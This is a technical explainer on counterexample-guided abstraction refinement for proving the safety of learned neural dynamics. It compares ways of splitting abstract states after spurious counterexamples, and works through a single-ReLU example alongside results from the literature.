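# Heuristics for splitting abstract states of learned dynamics after spurious counterexamples

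## Abstract states, spurious counterexamples and what a split must do

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for proving that a system with a huge or infinite number of states never enters a dangerous one. A verifier (the program that attempts the proof) groups the states into finitely many sets, records which sets can lead to which, and searches the resulting graph for a path to danger. If it finds a path that the real system cannot follow, it splits one of the sets and searches again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gave the method its standard form for hardware designs. In 2003, *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues) and, independently, *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, Dang and Ivančić)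 extended it to hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities such as position with discrete switches of mode. More recently, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) applied it to neural policies, which are neural networks that choose an agent's actions.

The method does not specify where to divide a set. One division may finish the proof, while another may leave the same spurious counterexample in place or start a series of divisions that never ends.

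### A model with one ReLU unit

A learned dynamics model is a trained neural network, or a system containing one, that maps the current state x to the next state, x' = f(x). The state is a list of numbers, such as a car's position and speed. The network may supply all of f, having learned from recordings how the system moves, or it may only pick the control action in a system whose physics engineers already know. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) analyses closed loops of the second kind. A run starts in an initial state and applies f repeatedly. The model is safe if no run ever enters an unsafe state.

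Many such networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLU units). A ReLU unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a total z, then outputs max(0, z). The unit is off when z is negative, so it outputs 0, and on when z is positive, so it outputs z. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so its slope can change only where a unit switches.

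The running example has a state of one number, x ≥ 0, and a single ReLU unit:

f(x) = x/2 + 1 + 3·max(0, x − 5)

Runs start in the interval [0, 1], and every x ≥ 7 is unsafe. Up to x = 5 the unit contributes nothing and f(x) = x/2 + 1. Above 5 it is on and f(x) = 3.5x − 14. The function increases everywhere and has two fixed points (states that map to themselves), at 2 and 5.6. Up to x = 5, each step halves the distance to 2, so a run from [0, 1] climbs towards 2 without reaching it. The run from 0, for example, continues through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Above 5.6, each step multiplies the distance from 5.6 by 3.5. A run that started at 5.7 would pass through 5.95 and 6.825 and then land near 9.9, which is unsafe. Runs from [0, 1] stay below 2, so the model is safe. Algebra is enough to show this because f is so small, but a verifier for a model with thousands of units has to work with sets of states.

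### Cells, edges and a path that no run follows

The verifier groups concrete states into cells, also called abstract states, and treats each cell as a single state. Cells are often boxes in a grid over the state space, but *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) places them in a compressed representation of the state that a network has learned.

The abstraction is the finite graph of these cells. In the original version of CEGAR, Clarke and colleagues put an edge from one cell to another exactly when at least one state in the first steps into the second. For continuous systems, the verifier can seldom compute exactly where a whole cell of states goes, so the hybrid-systems paper by Clarke and colleagues requires only that no such edge be missing and allows extra ones.

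In the running example, let A = [0, 1] be the initial cell, M = (1, 7) the middle cell and U = [7, ∞) the unsafe cell. The function maps A onto [1, 1.5], M onto (1.5, 10.5) and U onto [10.5, ∞). So A has edges to itself and to M, M has edges to itself and to U, and U has an edge only to itself.

If this graph had no path from A to U, the model would be safe and the verifier could stop, because every step of a run crosses an edge, so every run follows a path of cells. This property, called behavioural inclusion, is a theorem in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025). Extra edges do not invalidate the argument, since they can add paths but cannot remove any.

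The converse fails, as the example shows. The graph contains the path A, M, U. The edge from A to M exists because f carries the states (0, 1] of A into (1, 1.5]. The edge from M to U exists because 3.5x − 14 ≥ 7 exactly when x ≥ 6, so the states in [6, 7) step into U. But a run that has just arrived in (1, 1.5] is not in [6, 7), and one step later it is in (1.5, 1.75], still inside M. The path is a spurious counterexample, meaning a path of cells that leads from an initial cell to an unsafe one but that no run of the concrete model follows.

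M, the cell where the path breaks, has three parts. The reachable part, (1, 1.5], holds the states that real runs along the path can reach, which are called dead-end states in the literature. The failure-leading part, [6, 7), holds the bad states, which step into the next cell of the path. The remaining part, (1.5, 6), holds the states that are neither.

Verifiers of real networks can leave many cells undecided. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak performed on a convolutional-network controller whose state space was divided into a 100 × 100 grid. In 3,868 of the 10,000 cells, simulation found no failure, but the verifier could not rule one out.

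### The refinement loop

CEGAR responds to such a verdict with a loop:

1. **Check.** Search the graph for a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one. If there is none, the model is safe.
2. **Test the path.** Follow the path in the concrete model, cell by cell. If some run follows it to the end, the model is unsafe.
3. **Split.** If no run does, divide a cell so as to make the abstraction more precise.
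4. **Repeat** with the new graph.

The test is often hard to carry out because exact sets of successor states are rarely available. The verifier instead works with sets that are certain to contain the successors but may be too large. A proof of safety obtained this way still holds, but a spurious path can survive the test because the enlarged sets overlap. A surviving path therefore doesn't prove the system unsafe until the verifier finds an actual failing run, or reaches the unsafe cell using sets that contain only real successors. In the hybrid-systems paper, Clarke and colleagues say that if the bounds are tight and a spurious path still survives, the margin between the reachable and unsafe states must be slim. They would rather redesign the system to widen the margin than keep refining. That advice suits a hand-built controller, but widening the margin of a trained network means training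 it again, and the new network needs a new proof.

### Two causes of a spurious path

The path A, M, U is spurious because M groups states that behave differently. States just above 1 drift towards 2, while states from 6 upwards jump into U. More precise arithmetic would not remove the path, since every edge in the example comes from an exact calculation. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a traffic light. Merging green and yellow into one cell, "go", gives that cell an edge to itself, because green turns to yellow. The graph then allows the light to stay on "go" for ever, although the real light always returns to red.

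A spurious path can also come from bounding the network's output too loosely. Suppose the running example is a feedback loop. The physics adds a control u to the state, x' = x + u, and the network computes u = 1 − x/2 + 3·max(0, x − 5). The sum is the same f as before. Cutting M at 4 gives the cell (1, 4], whose true image, (1.5, 3], is well inside it. If a verifier first bounds u over the whole cell, it gets −1 ≤ u < 0.5. If it then allows every such u at every x, it obtains the interval (0, 4.5) and draws an edge from (1, 4] to (4, 7) that no state takes. Everett and colleagues object to this shortcut in earlier work because the controller does not output both of its extremes at every state.

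Loosely enclosing a cell's image can add many spurious edges to the graph. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) built a 10,000-cell graph for the mountain car under a learned policy. In this standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. When they enclosed each cell's image in an upright box, one cell had as many as 80 successors. Polytopes, which fit the image more closely, reduced the maximum to 51. Sampling found at most 10 successors for any cell. Sampling finds only real edges but can miss some, so the true maximum is between 10 and 51, and at least 29 of the 80 successors were artefacts of the box.

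The two causes call for different repairs. If the verifier has merged states that behave differently, it must split the cell. If an edge is false, the verifier can delete it once a tighter calculation shows that no state takes it. The hybrid-systems version of CEGAR has a separate operation for this, called purging. Yavuz (2017), in *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement*, makes the same distinction for programs with unbounded integers. In her setting, approximation means enlarging a growing set so that the calculation stops. Her tool first determines whether abstraction or approximation produced the false path, then adds a new condition on states if it was abstraction, or postpones the enlargement if it was approximation.

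The separation is not complete, because smaller cells also give tighter bounds. In the feedback version of the example, the hasty upper bound on a cell (a, b] with b ≤ 5 exceeds the true one by (b − a)/2, half the cell's width. With these bounds no single cut of M can complete the proof, since the bound on (1, c] always exceeds c. Two cuts, at 2 and at 4, are enough, because the hasty bounds then place the successors of A, (1, 2] and (2, 4] in [0.5, 2], (1, 2.5) and (1, 4) respectively, so none of these successors exceeds 4. Tightening the network bounds, for instance by fixing which ReLU units are on, would make the extra cell unnecessary.

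### How much a split achieves

There are three levels of progress in splitting, from weakest to strongest. Strict refinement means that at least two states that shared a cell no longer do, which any split into two non-empty pieces achieves. Trace removal means that the spurious counterexample just found cannot recur along any path through the pieces of the old cells. Termination means that the loop ends after finitely many splits, with either a proof or a real failure.

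With exact edges, a single cut of M at a point c, into (1, c] and (c, 7), can end in any of these ways:

| Cut point | Shortest remaining path to U | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < c < 1.5 | A, (c, 7), U | strict refinement only |
| 1.5 ≤ c < 2 | A, (1, c], (c, 7), U | trace removal |
| 2 ≤ c ≤ 5.6 | none | proof complete |
| 5.6 < c < 6 | A, (1, c], (c, 7), U | trace removal |
| 6 ≤ c < 7 | A, (1, c], U | strict refinement only |

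The middle row follows from a short calculation. Because f is increasing, it maps (1, c] onto (1.5, f(c)], which lies inside (1, c] exactly when f(c) ≤ c. For c up to 5, this condition is c/2 + 1 ≤ c, or c ≥ 2. For c above 5, it is 3.5c − 14 ≤ c, or c ≤ 5.6. The cell (1, c] is therefore inductive for every c from 2 to 5.6, meaning that the dynamics never leaves it. The initial cell A steps only into [1, 1.5], which A and (1, c] together cover. The graph still has an edge from (c, 7) to U, but no path leads from A to (c, 7), so the proof is complete with four cells.

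The set [0, c] now meets the three conditions for an inductive invariant that Rümmer (2025) sets out in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*. It contains every initial state (initiation), no step leads out of it (consecution), and it contains no unsafe state (sufficiency). Consecution is the hardest to meet. In the example, x stays below 6 in every run, but a cut just below 6 fails because the cell also contains states such as 5.8, which steps to 6.3. No run visits 5.8, but the graph does not record that. Rümmer gives the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers in two variables, a and b. The condition a ≥ 0 holds throughout every run, but it is not inductive, because the unreachable state a = 0, b = −1 satisfies it and leads to a negative a.

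Trace removal can similarly leave other paths to U. A cut at 1.8 permanently removes the path A, M, U, but the path A, (1, 1.8], (1.8, 7), U remains. In terms of the old cells this is A, M, M, U, which the graph already contained because M has an edge to itself. More generally, Rümmer notes that the refinement he describes excludes all paths to an error of the same length as the spurious one, but paths of other lengths may remain.

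Some methods do not guarantee that a single refinement step rules out the spurious counterexample that prompted it. For example, the scheme in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) merges the neurons of a network instead of the states of a system, and refines by undoing the merge that seems to have reduced accuracy the most. In the hybrid-systems version of CEGAR, too, the counterexample path can remain after a split by passing through one of the two new cells. The verifier then continues along the path until it finds an edge to delete.

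In a system with finitely many states, splitting must eventually stop because every cell contains at least one state, as Clarke and colleagues noted in 2000. With infinitely many states, splitting may never stop, and for some models no finite abstraction is enough to answer the question. Four cells are enough for the running example, so if splitting runs forever on it, the splitting rule is at fault.

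An example in the hybrid-systems paper shows that the choice of split can determine whether the verifier finishes. Douglas Hofstadter's MU-puzzle asks whether four rewriting rules can turn the string MI into MU. The verifier starts with two cells, one for strings whose number of I's leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and one for all other strings. If it computes successors exactly and refines accordingly, the loop never ends. Clarke and colleagues then replace the exact successors with a much cruder set, based only on the fact that each step keeps or doubles the remainder. This time the verifier splits the second cell into remainder 0 and remainder 2, finds no path from remainder 1 to remainder 0, where MU belongs, and finishes after one split. The cruder calculation gave a better split because it ignored every detail of the strings except the remainder, but it took human insight to know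 that the remainder was what mattered.

### What a split costs

One way to judge a split is by how much it enlarges the abstraction. If the verifier splits only the failing cell, each split adds one cell. Many methods instead add a predicate, a yes-or-no condition on states such as x ≤ 4, and apply it everywhere, so that it divides every cell it crosses. With k predicates the graph can have up to 2^k cells, as Rümmer notes. The number of cells needed for a given accuracy also grows with dimension. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer build on an information-theoretic lower bound on the average squared error. For a system with n state variables and N cells, this bound shrinks only as N^(−2/n), so halving the corresponding bound on the root-mean-square error takes 2^n times as many cells. However, the bound concerns accuracy averaged over the whole state space, while a safety proof needs accuracy only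 in certain places, which CEGAR is designed to find.

The other measures are the number of splits and the solver time per split, which need not rise or fall with size. The original CEGAR tool needed only three refinement steps to find an unknown bug in a Fujitsu processor design with about 500 registers. On the mountain car, Peper and colleagues began with 400 cells and ended with about 6,500, and building the abstraction took 77 minutes with boxes and 149 with polytopes. The share of truly good starting cells they could verify rose from 8% to 43% with boxes. Yet their uniform grid of 10,000 cells, with no refinement, took 0.2 seconds to build with boxes and verified 84%.

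This is partly because the property to be verified was that the car eventually reaches the top. A cell with an edge to itself can appear to violate that property for ever, and CEGAR is poor at removing such edges. The same weakness probably accounts for the steered-vehicle example, where refinement increased the number of cells from 8,000 to about 15,000 and the verified share fell from 9% to 4.5% with boxes. Such edges are less damaging for safety properties, so the comparison might come out differently there. Still, a plain grid in two dimensions takes little computation, so a splitting rule that needs minutes of solver time has to save a great many cells to be worthwhile.

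## Separating reachable states from states that lead to failure

The original CEGAR method splits the failing cell to put its reachable states and the states that lead to failure in separate cells. A spurious path exists only because some cell contains both kinds of state, so this is the most direct repair. The method leaves open where to put states of neither kind.

### Following the path cell by cell

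The verifier first has to find the cell where the path breaks. The procedure for this, SplitPATH, carries a set of states S along the path:

1. Let S be the initial states in the first cell.
2. Store S as S_prev. Compute all successors of S and keep only those in the next cell of the path. They become the new S.
3. Repeat step 2 until S is empty or the path ends.
4. If S is not empty at the end, some run follows the whole path and the model is unsafe. If S became empty on the way, the path is spurious, the last cell before that point is the failing cell, and S_prev is its reachable part.

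In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the 2003 journal version, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues work through a system with states 1 to 12, grouped into the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The spurious path visits the four cells in order. SplitPATH starts with S = {1, 2, 3}, continues with {4, 5, 6} and then {9}, and finds no reachable states in the fourth cell. The path therefore fails at the third cell, whose reachable part is {9}. State 7 has a transition into the fourth cell but cannot be reached along the path, so the failure-leading part is {7}. State 8 cannot be reached along the path and has no transition into the fourth cell, so the remaining part is {8}.

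In the running example, S is first [0, 1], then (1, 1.5], then empty, so SplitPATH returns M as the failing cell and (1, 1.5] as its reachable part.

The same test works for properties that only an endless loop can violate. If the smallest cell on the loop has m states, the verifier unrolls the loop m + 1 times. A run that long must visit some state in that cell twice, so it can repeat the steps between the two visits forever. With continuous states, m is infinite, so this bound is useless for most learned dynamics.

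### When the separation removes the path

A new cell has an edge to the next cell of the path only if it contains a failure-leading state, so any version of the path that survives the split must pass through a new cell that contains failure-leading states and no reachable ones. If the split in the 12-state system produces the cells {7} and {8, 9}, only {7} has an edge to the fourth cell. States 4, 5 and 6 lead to 9 but not to 7, so the second cell has no edge to {7} and the split eliminates the path.

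Removing a spurious counterexample can take more than one split. Suppose the first cell is {p, q}, only p is initial, and p steps to r while q steps to s. The second cell is {r, s}, and only s steps to an unsafe state. Separating r from s leaves an edge from {p, q} to {s}, because q still shares a cell with p. The verifier then finds a version of the path through {s}, which breaks at the first cell, and has to separate p from q as well. Clarke and colleagues describe the counterexample as eliminated after one split, which is true of the original sequence of cells but not always of versions of it that pass through the new pieces. Each two-way split moves the break one cell closer to the start, so if the path visits no cell twice and breaks at its i-th cell, at most i splits are needed to remove every version.

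The hybrid-systems version does this in one pass. It splits off the reachable part of every cell along the path, not just the last, and deletes the edges from each reachable part to the rest of the next cell. This removes all versions of the path together but adds up to one cell for each cell on the path.

On a finite system, the loop must end whichever pieces the verifier chooses, because N states grouped into m initial cells allow at most N − m splits. The 12-state system allows at most eight.

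### Why the smallest separating split is hard to find

Many splits separate the reachable states from the states that lead to failure, and the coarsest, meaning the one with the fewest cells, is preferable. Clarke and colleagues proved in 2000 that finding it is NP-hard in general, but that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if every concrete state in the abstract state belongs to one of these two groups.

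The difficulty comes from the required shape of the cells. A hardware state is a list of variable values, and the method groups the values of each variable, or of each small cluster of related variables, separately. A cell combines one group from each variable or cluster, like a box in a grid. To split a cell, the verifier must divide the groups.

With two coordinates, the failing cell is a table with a row for each value of the first coordinate and a column for each value of the second. An entry is 0 if its state is reachable, 1 if it leads to failure, and x otherwise. Two rows or two columns may stay in the same group unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. The coarsest split merges rows and columns into the smallest table.

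If the table has no x, two columns can merge only if they are identical, so grouping the identical columns gives the single best answer. This no longer holds once the table contains an x, which is compatible with both 0 and 1. Column A may then be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict. The verifier has to choose whether to merge B with A or with C, and each choice affects which other merges are possible.

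The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing the nodes of a graph into as few cliques as possible, and reduces it to this one. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. Every node gets a column and a row, with 1 on the diagonal, x where an edge joins two nodes, and 0 elsewhere. Two columns are compatible exactly when an edge joins their nodes, so a group of mergeable columns is a clique. A few extra rows and columns prevent any other merging. Clarke and colleagues also sketch a proof that even a good approximation is probably infeasible, because it would yield a good approximation of the number of colours a graph needs.

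### PolyRefine and the remaining part

PolyRefine, the polynomial algorithm for the easy case, goes through the coordinates one at a time. For two values a and b of a coordinate, it compares the slice of the reachable part at a with the slice at b. A slice lists the values of the other coordinates that complete a reachable state. If the slices differ, PolyRefine puts a and b into different groups; otherwise, it keeps them together.

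If there is no remaining part, each of these separations is necessary. When the slices of a and b differ, some combination of the other values gives a reachable state with one of a and b and a failure-leading state with the other. These two states differ only in this coordinate, so only separating a from b can separate them. The separations are also sufficient. Suppose a reachable state and a failure-leading state still shared a cell. Changing the first state into the second, one coordinate at a time, would replace each value with one that has an equal slice. The state would therefore stay reachable throughout, but the second state is failure-leading, a contradiction.

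When there is a remaining part, the original tool merges it into the failure-leading part and runs PolyRefine on the result. This always separates the reachable states from the failure-leading ones, but may produce many more cells than necessary. Take a cell with two coordinates that each have the values 1, 2 and 3. Let (1, 1) and (2, 2) be reachable, and let the three states with first coordinate 3 be failure-leading. Dividing the first coordinate into {1, 2} and {3} separates them with two cells. After the merge, however, the reachable slices at 1, 2 and 3 are {1}, {2} and the empty set in both coordinates. Because these slices all differ, PolyRefine produces nine cells. If the remaining states were merged into the reachable part instead, PolyRefine would produce the two-cell split. Swapping the reachable and failure-leading states in this example reverses the outcome, so neither way of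 merging is always better.

Clarke and colleagues mention the opposite merge, and a case-by-case assignment, as alternatives. They report good results with their own choice but don't compare it with these alternatives. Their timings are for the whole tool. For example, it checked an industrial design with 190 variables in 15 seconds, while a model checker that only discarded variables unable to affect the property took 617 seconds.

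The problem is no longer hard if cells may have any shape, because the failing cell can then be split into its reachable part and everything else. Tian and Duan (2010), in *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking*, do something similar by adding an artificial variable that has one value on the reachable part, another on the part that leads to failure, and is undefined elsewhere. This splits only the failing cell, into at most three cells, whereas dividing a group of values also splits every other cell that uses the group. Tian and Duan note that merging the remaining part into one of the others would leave one fewer cell, but that the merged cell may fail again later. They report no experiments. The verifier also has to store the exact shape of each part, which can be complicated.

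### Choosing which variables to reveal

Another approach hides most of a circuit's variables and treats all states with the same visible values as one cell. The verifier refines the cells by making some hidden variables visible. *SAT based Abstraction-Refinement using ILP and Machine Learning Techniques* (Clarke, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) calls choosing these variables the state separation problem, where the goal is to find the fewest hidden variables such that every reachable state differs from every failure-leading state in at least one of them.

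Integer linear programming finds a smallest set of hidden variables that separates the reachable states from those that lead to failure. Each hidden variable v gets a number that is 1 if the verifier reveals v and 0 if it doesn't, and the solver minimises the sum. For each pair of a reachable state and a state that leads to failure, a constraint requires the verifier to reveal at least one variable on which they differ. Suppose the reachable states are 0101 and 1110, and the states that lead to failure are 1111 and 0001. The states 0101 and 1111 differ in the first and third positions, so v1 + v3 ≥ 1. The pair 0101 and 0001 requires v2, and the pair 1110 and 1111 requires v4. The fourth pair differs in every position, so revealing v2 already separates it. The smallest solutions therefore reveal v2, v4 and either v1 or v3.

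A decision tree takes less computation but may reveal more variables than necessary. It separates the two kinds of state by testing one variable at a time, each time using the variable that best sorts the remaining examples. The verifier then reveals every variable that the tree tests. In the example, the tree tests v1 first and then v2 or v4, which happens to be optimal.

Real circuits have too many states to list, so both methods work on samples from a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula. Variables that separate the sampled states may not separate other pairs of states, so the spurious path can remain after the split. The more thorough variant uses the solver to find a pair that the current variables don't separate, adds it to the samples and repeats until no such pair exists.

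This variant was usually the fastest on abstractions of a Synopsys interface circuit. On one of them, the decision tree took 2,072 seconds with ordinary sampling and 3 seconds with targeted sampling. On another, in a second set of runs, targeted sampling was slower, taking 15,120 seconds compared with 85 for ordinary sampling and 1,754 for model checking without abstraction. Completely separating the two parts can therefore still produce an abstraction that is much harder to check.

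*A Probabilistic Learning Approach for Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (He, Song and colleagues, 2006) treats the task as set covering, in which each variable covers the pairs of states that it separates. It searches for a small cover with an evolutionary algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate solutions. *Heuristic-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (He, Song and colleagues, 2009) replaces this search with a greedy rule that always reveals the variable that separates the most remaining pairs. The table gives their results for random benchmarks with 30 hidden variables, 500 reachable states and 300 states that lead to failure.

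| Method | Pairs used | Time | Variables revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (2006) | sampled | 1,836 s | 30 |
| Evolutionary search (2006) | sampled | 1.3 s | 7 |
| Decision tree (2009) | all | 1,778 s | 30 |
| Greedy rule (2009) | all | 0.2 s | 15 |
| Greedy rule (2009) | sampled | 1.1 s | 9 |

The speed-up is large, but the sampling procedure may leave some pairs unseparated. It discards a pair if the current variables separate it, and does not check that pair again after choosing new variables. The smallest sets are doubtful because seven two-valued variables have only 128 combinations. If the generator drew the states uniformly, at least one of the 500 states would almost certainly share a combination with one of the 300. On three real circuits, the greedy rule and the decision tree each needed only one variable, and the difference in time was less than half a second.

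When the greedy rule uses all pairs, it reveals at most 1 + ln(p) times the minimum number of variables, where p is the largest number of pairs that one variable separates. This does not contradict the pessimistic result about approximating the coarsest split, which concerns the number of cells, not variables. Each additional two-valued variable can double the number of cells, so revealing 15 variables instead of 10 can produce 32 times as many cells.

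### Continuous states and the cost of a network

A continuous variable can take infinitely many values, so revealing it completely would give infinitely many cells. The verifier has to cut the variable's range instead, which requires locating the reachable states and the states that lead to failure. Usually it can compute only an enclosure of each group, which is a set certain to contain that group. If the enclosures are disjoint, any cut between them separates the two groups.

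If the enclosures of the reachable and failure-leading states overlap, the verifier can't show that any cut separates the two sets, because states in the overlap might be reachable, failure-leading or neither. It can compute tighter enclosures or cut anyway. Smaller cells may give better bounds, but the cut guarantees only that the new abstraction is strictly finer.

In the running example, loose bounds quickly shrink the gap between the reachable states in M and those that lead to failure. The true sets are (1, 1.5] and [6, 7), which are 4.5 apart. Suppose we bound the feedback version, x' = x + u, by allowing every control value that occurs in a cell at every state of that cell. On A, u lies between 0.5 and 1, so the successors lie in [0.5, 2] and the reachable enclosure in M is (1, 2]. On M, u lies between −1.5 and 3.5, so every state above 3.5 might step to 7 or beyond. After a single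 step in each direction, the gap is only 1.5.

For a ReLU network, the exact parts are computable in principle. The network is linear wherever no unit switches, so the image of a polytope is a union of polytopes, one for each activation pattern (which units are on and which are off) that occurs in the original polytope. The set of states that step into a given polytope is also a union of polytopes. With N units there are up to 2^N patterns, and after k steps up to 2^(Nk) pieces. A small cell usually contains only a few patterns, but a coarse abstraction starts with large cells. Enclosures avoid this growth, but their errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure. Even exact parts may be too irregular for a single straight cut to separate. Interpolants, conditions that cut between the two parts, and support-vector machines, which separate sampled states, can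 both be used to find a simpler boundary.

In the hybrid-systems paper, Clarke and colleagues reduced computation by calculating successors precisely only where necessary. They combined two methods. The tight method encloses all trajectories in polyhedra. The coarse method finds the smallest distance between any trajectory and the next cell. If that distance is positive, it deletes the edge; otherwise, it treats the whole next cell as reachable. They also tried checking single edges and two-step fragments before whole paths, since one impossible fragment rules out every path that contains it.

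| Model | Method | Paths examined | Tight computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering | tight only | 3 | 5 | 185 s |
| Car steering | coarse, then tight | 3 | 3 | 69 s |
| Car steering | fragments first | 2 | 1 | 20 s |
| Cruise control | coarse, then tight | 46 | 11 | 495 s |
| Cruise control | fragments first | 10 | 1 | 43 s |

On the cruise control, checking fragments first also reduced the final abstraction from 29 cells to 15. CheckMate, an existing tool for hybrid systems, needed 728 seconds for the same model. Short fragments keep the abstraction smaller because the verifier splits fewer cells. When it splits every cell between the entry and the exit of a loop in the graph, it opens the loop and creates a new path to refute. Both models have three continuous variables and hand-written controllers, so the absolute times are of little use for predicting times with networks.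 The saving may well carry over, since the tight computation is the step that a network slows down.

### Two cuts that never finish

Separating reachable states from states that lead to failure may not end the refinement loop, even when both parts are exact. In the running example, every cut between the two parts gives two cells, so minimising the number of cells does not favour any particular cut. The choice depends on the rule for assigning the remaining states.

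Suppose first that the remaining part joins the failure-leading part, as in the original heuristic. The cut falls at 1.5, the edge of the reachable part, and gives the cells (1, 1.5] and (1.5, 7). The shortest path to U is now A, (1, 1.5], (1.5, 7), U. Runs along this path reach (1.5, 1.75] in the third cell, so the next cut is at 1.75, and the one after that is at 1.875. The n-th cut is at 2 − 2^(−n).

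If the remaining part is grouped with the reachable part, the first cut is at 6 and produces (1, 6) and [6, 7). The new path is A, (1, 6), [6, 7), U. It breaks at (1, 6), where states with 3.5x − 14 ≥ 6, or x ≥ 5.714, lead to failure. The n-th cut is at 5.6 + 0.4/3.5^(n−1).

| Cut | Edge of the reachable part | Edge of the failure-leading part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 5.714 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 5.633 |
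| 4 | 1.9375 | 5.609 |
| Limit | 2 | 5.6 |

Either limit would be a successful cut, but neither sequence reaches its limit. Each cut removes every version of the path that prompted it, but then a path one step longer appears. After n cuts, the verifier has shown only that no run becomes unsafe within n + 1 steps, which it could have shown by computing the reachable states directly. Trace removal therefore does not guarantee termination when there are infinitely many states, even if four cells would be enough for a proof.

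Rounding would eventually stop the first sequence on a computer. In single precision, no number lies between 2 − 2^(−23) and 2, so the sequence would end after about two dozen cuts. The number of cuts is this small because each step halves the distance to 2. If each step reduced the distance by only one per cent, the verifier would need roughly a thousand cuts, and a model with several state variables could need far more cells.

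A successful cut has to divide the remaining part somewhere between 2 and 5.6. Tian and Duan come close to this by defining the other two parts more broadly. They count a state as reachable if a run can arrive there after any number of steps inside the cell, and as failure-leading if a run from it can leave for the next cell after any number of steps. In M, these parts are (1, 2) and (5.6, 7), and one three-way split completes the proof. But they compute the parts by adding one step at a time until nothing changes, and this process is certain to end only if the cell is finite. It never ends in M, so the verifier would have to work out the limits in some other way.

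Loose bounds can succeed here where exact ones fail, as in the MU-puzzle. The hasty enclosure of the reachable part was (1, 2], so the original heuristic would cut at 2 instead of 1.5. With exact edges, this cut completes the proof. With hasty edges, the verifier needs one more round, in which it bounds the successors of (1, 2] by (1, 2.5) and cuts at 2.5. The hasty successors of (2, 2.5) also stay below 2.5. The error happened to push the cut past the fixed point at 2. If it had pushed the cut beyond 5.6, the first cell would have included states that lead to failure.

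## Halving the offending cell

Geometric bisection cuts the failing cell through the middle. Choosing the cut takes almost no computation because the verifier doesn't have to work out which of the cell's states are reachable or which lead to failure. In the running example, bisection cuts M = (1, 7) at 4. Any cut from 2 to 5.6 completes the proof, so one halving is enough, whereas exact separation never terminates.

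Halving works here because the successful cuts fill an interval 3.6 wide, and any interval inside M that is more than 3 wide contains the middle of M. In a larger cell, halving may need a few more cuts. Suppose the unsafe states began at 12 instead of 7, so that M was (1, 12). The first cut, at 6.5, would fail because states just below 6.5 step above it. The path would then break at (1, 6.5], and the next cut, at 3.75, would complete the proof. Halving can place a cut inside the successful interval, whereas exact separation approaches the interval's edge in ever smaller steps.

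Halving also works with the hasty bounds on the feedback version. After the cut at 4, these bounds leave a false edge from (1, 4] to (4, 7). The verifier halves (1, 4] at 2.5. The successors of (1, 2.5] then lie in (0.75, 3), and those of (2.5, 4] lie in (1.5, 3.75). No successor exceeds 4, so the proof is complete after two cuts, the fewest possible with these bounds.

Halving the cell once guarantees only strict refinement, because the reachable and failure-leading states may end up in the same half. Any stronger guarantee requires repeated halving.

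### How small the cells must become

Let d be the largest distance between two states in the same cell. If d is small enough, every path through the cells stays close to a real run. How small d must be depends on how fast neighbouring states move apart under the model f. The model has Lipschitz constant L if two states at distance e always have successors at most L·e apart.

Take a path of cells C0, C1, …, CT that starts in an initial cell. Each edge exists because some state s_i in C_i has its successor in the next cell. Now compare these states with a real run x_0, x_1, …, x_T that starts from an initial state in C0:

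1. The states s_0 and x_0 share a cell, so they are at most d apart.
2. If s_i and x_i are at most e apart, their successors are at most L·e apart.
3. Every state in the next cell is at most d from the successor of s_i, so it is at most L·e + d from x_(i+1).

After T steps, the path is at most d(1 + L + … + L^T) from the run. If every run stays further than this from all unsafe states for T steps, no path of T steps can reach an unsafe cell. So if a model is safe with some margin and every cell keeps shrinking, the model is eventually proved safe over T steps.

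The number of cells can be very large. For L = 2 and T = 10, the sum is 2,047, so a margin of 0.1 requires d to be about 0.00005. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a unit square then needs about 4·10^8 square cells. Each additional step roughly halves the permitted d and so quadruples the number of cells.

This calculation often requires far smaller cells than necessary because it applies the largest stretching factor everywhere. In the running example, L is 3.5 because of the steep part above 5. Runs stay at least 5 away from the unsafe states, but the formula for ten steps still requires cells about 0.000013 wide, or some 460,000 cells in M. Below 5, however, f halves distances, so a path strays by at most d(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is less than 2d. Real runs stay below 2, so with cells 1.5 wide, every path stays below 5, where the factor of one half applies and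 no state steps into U. Four cells in M are enough for this argument, which covers any number of steps.

The same holds for any model with L below 1, because the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L). *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) divides the state space into boxes to prove that a learned controller makes neighbouring runs converge. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the network and its derivatives over each box, and these bounds become exact as the boxes shrink to points. Loose bounds need not invalidate the guarantee, because if they overshoot by at most c·d at each step, the path strays at most 1 + c times as far. For the hasty bounds below 5, c is 1/2.

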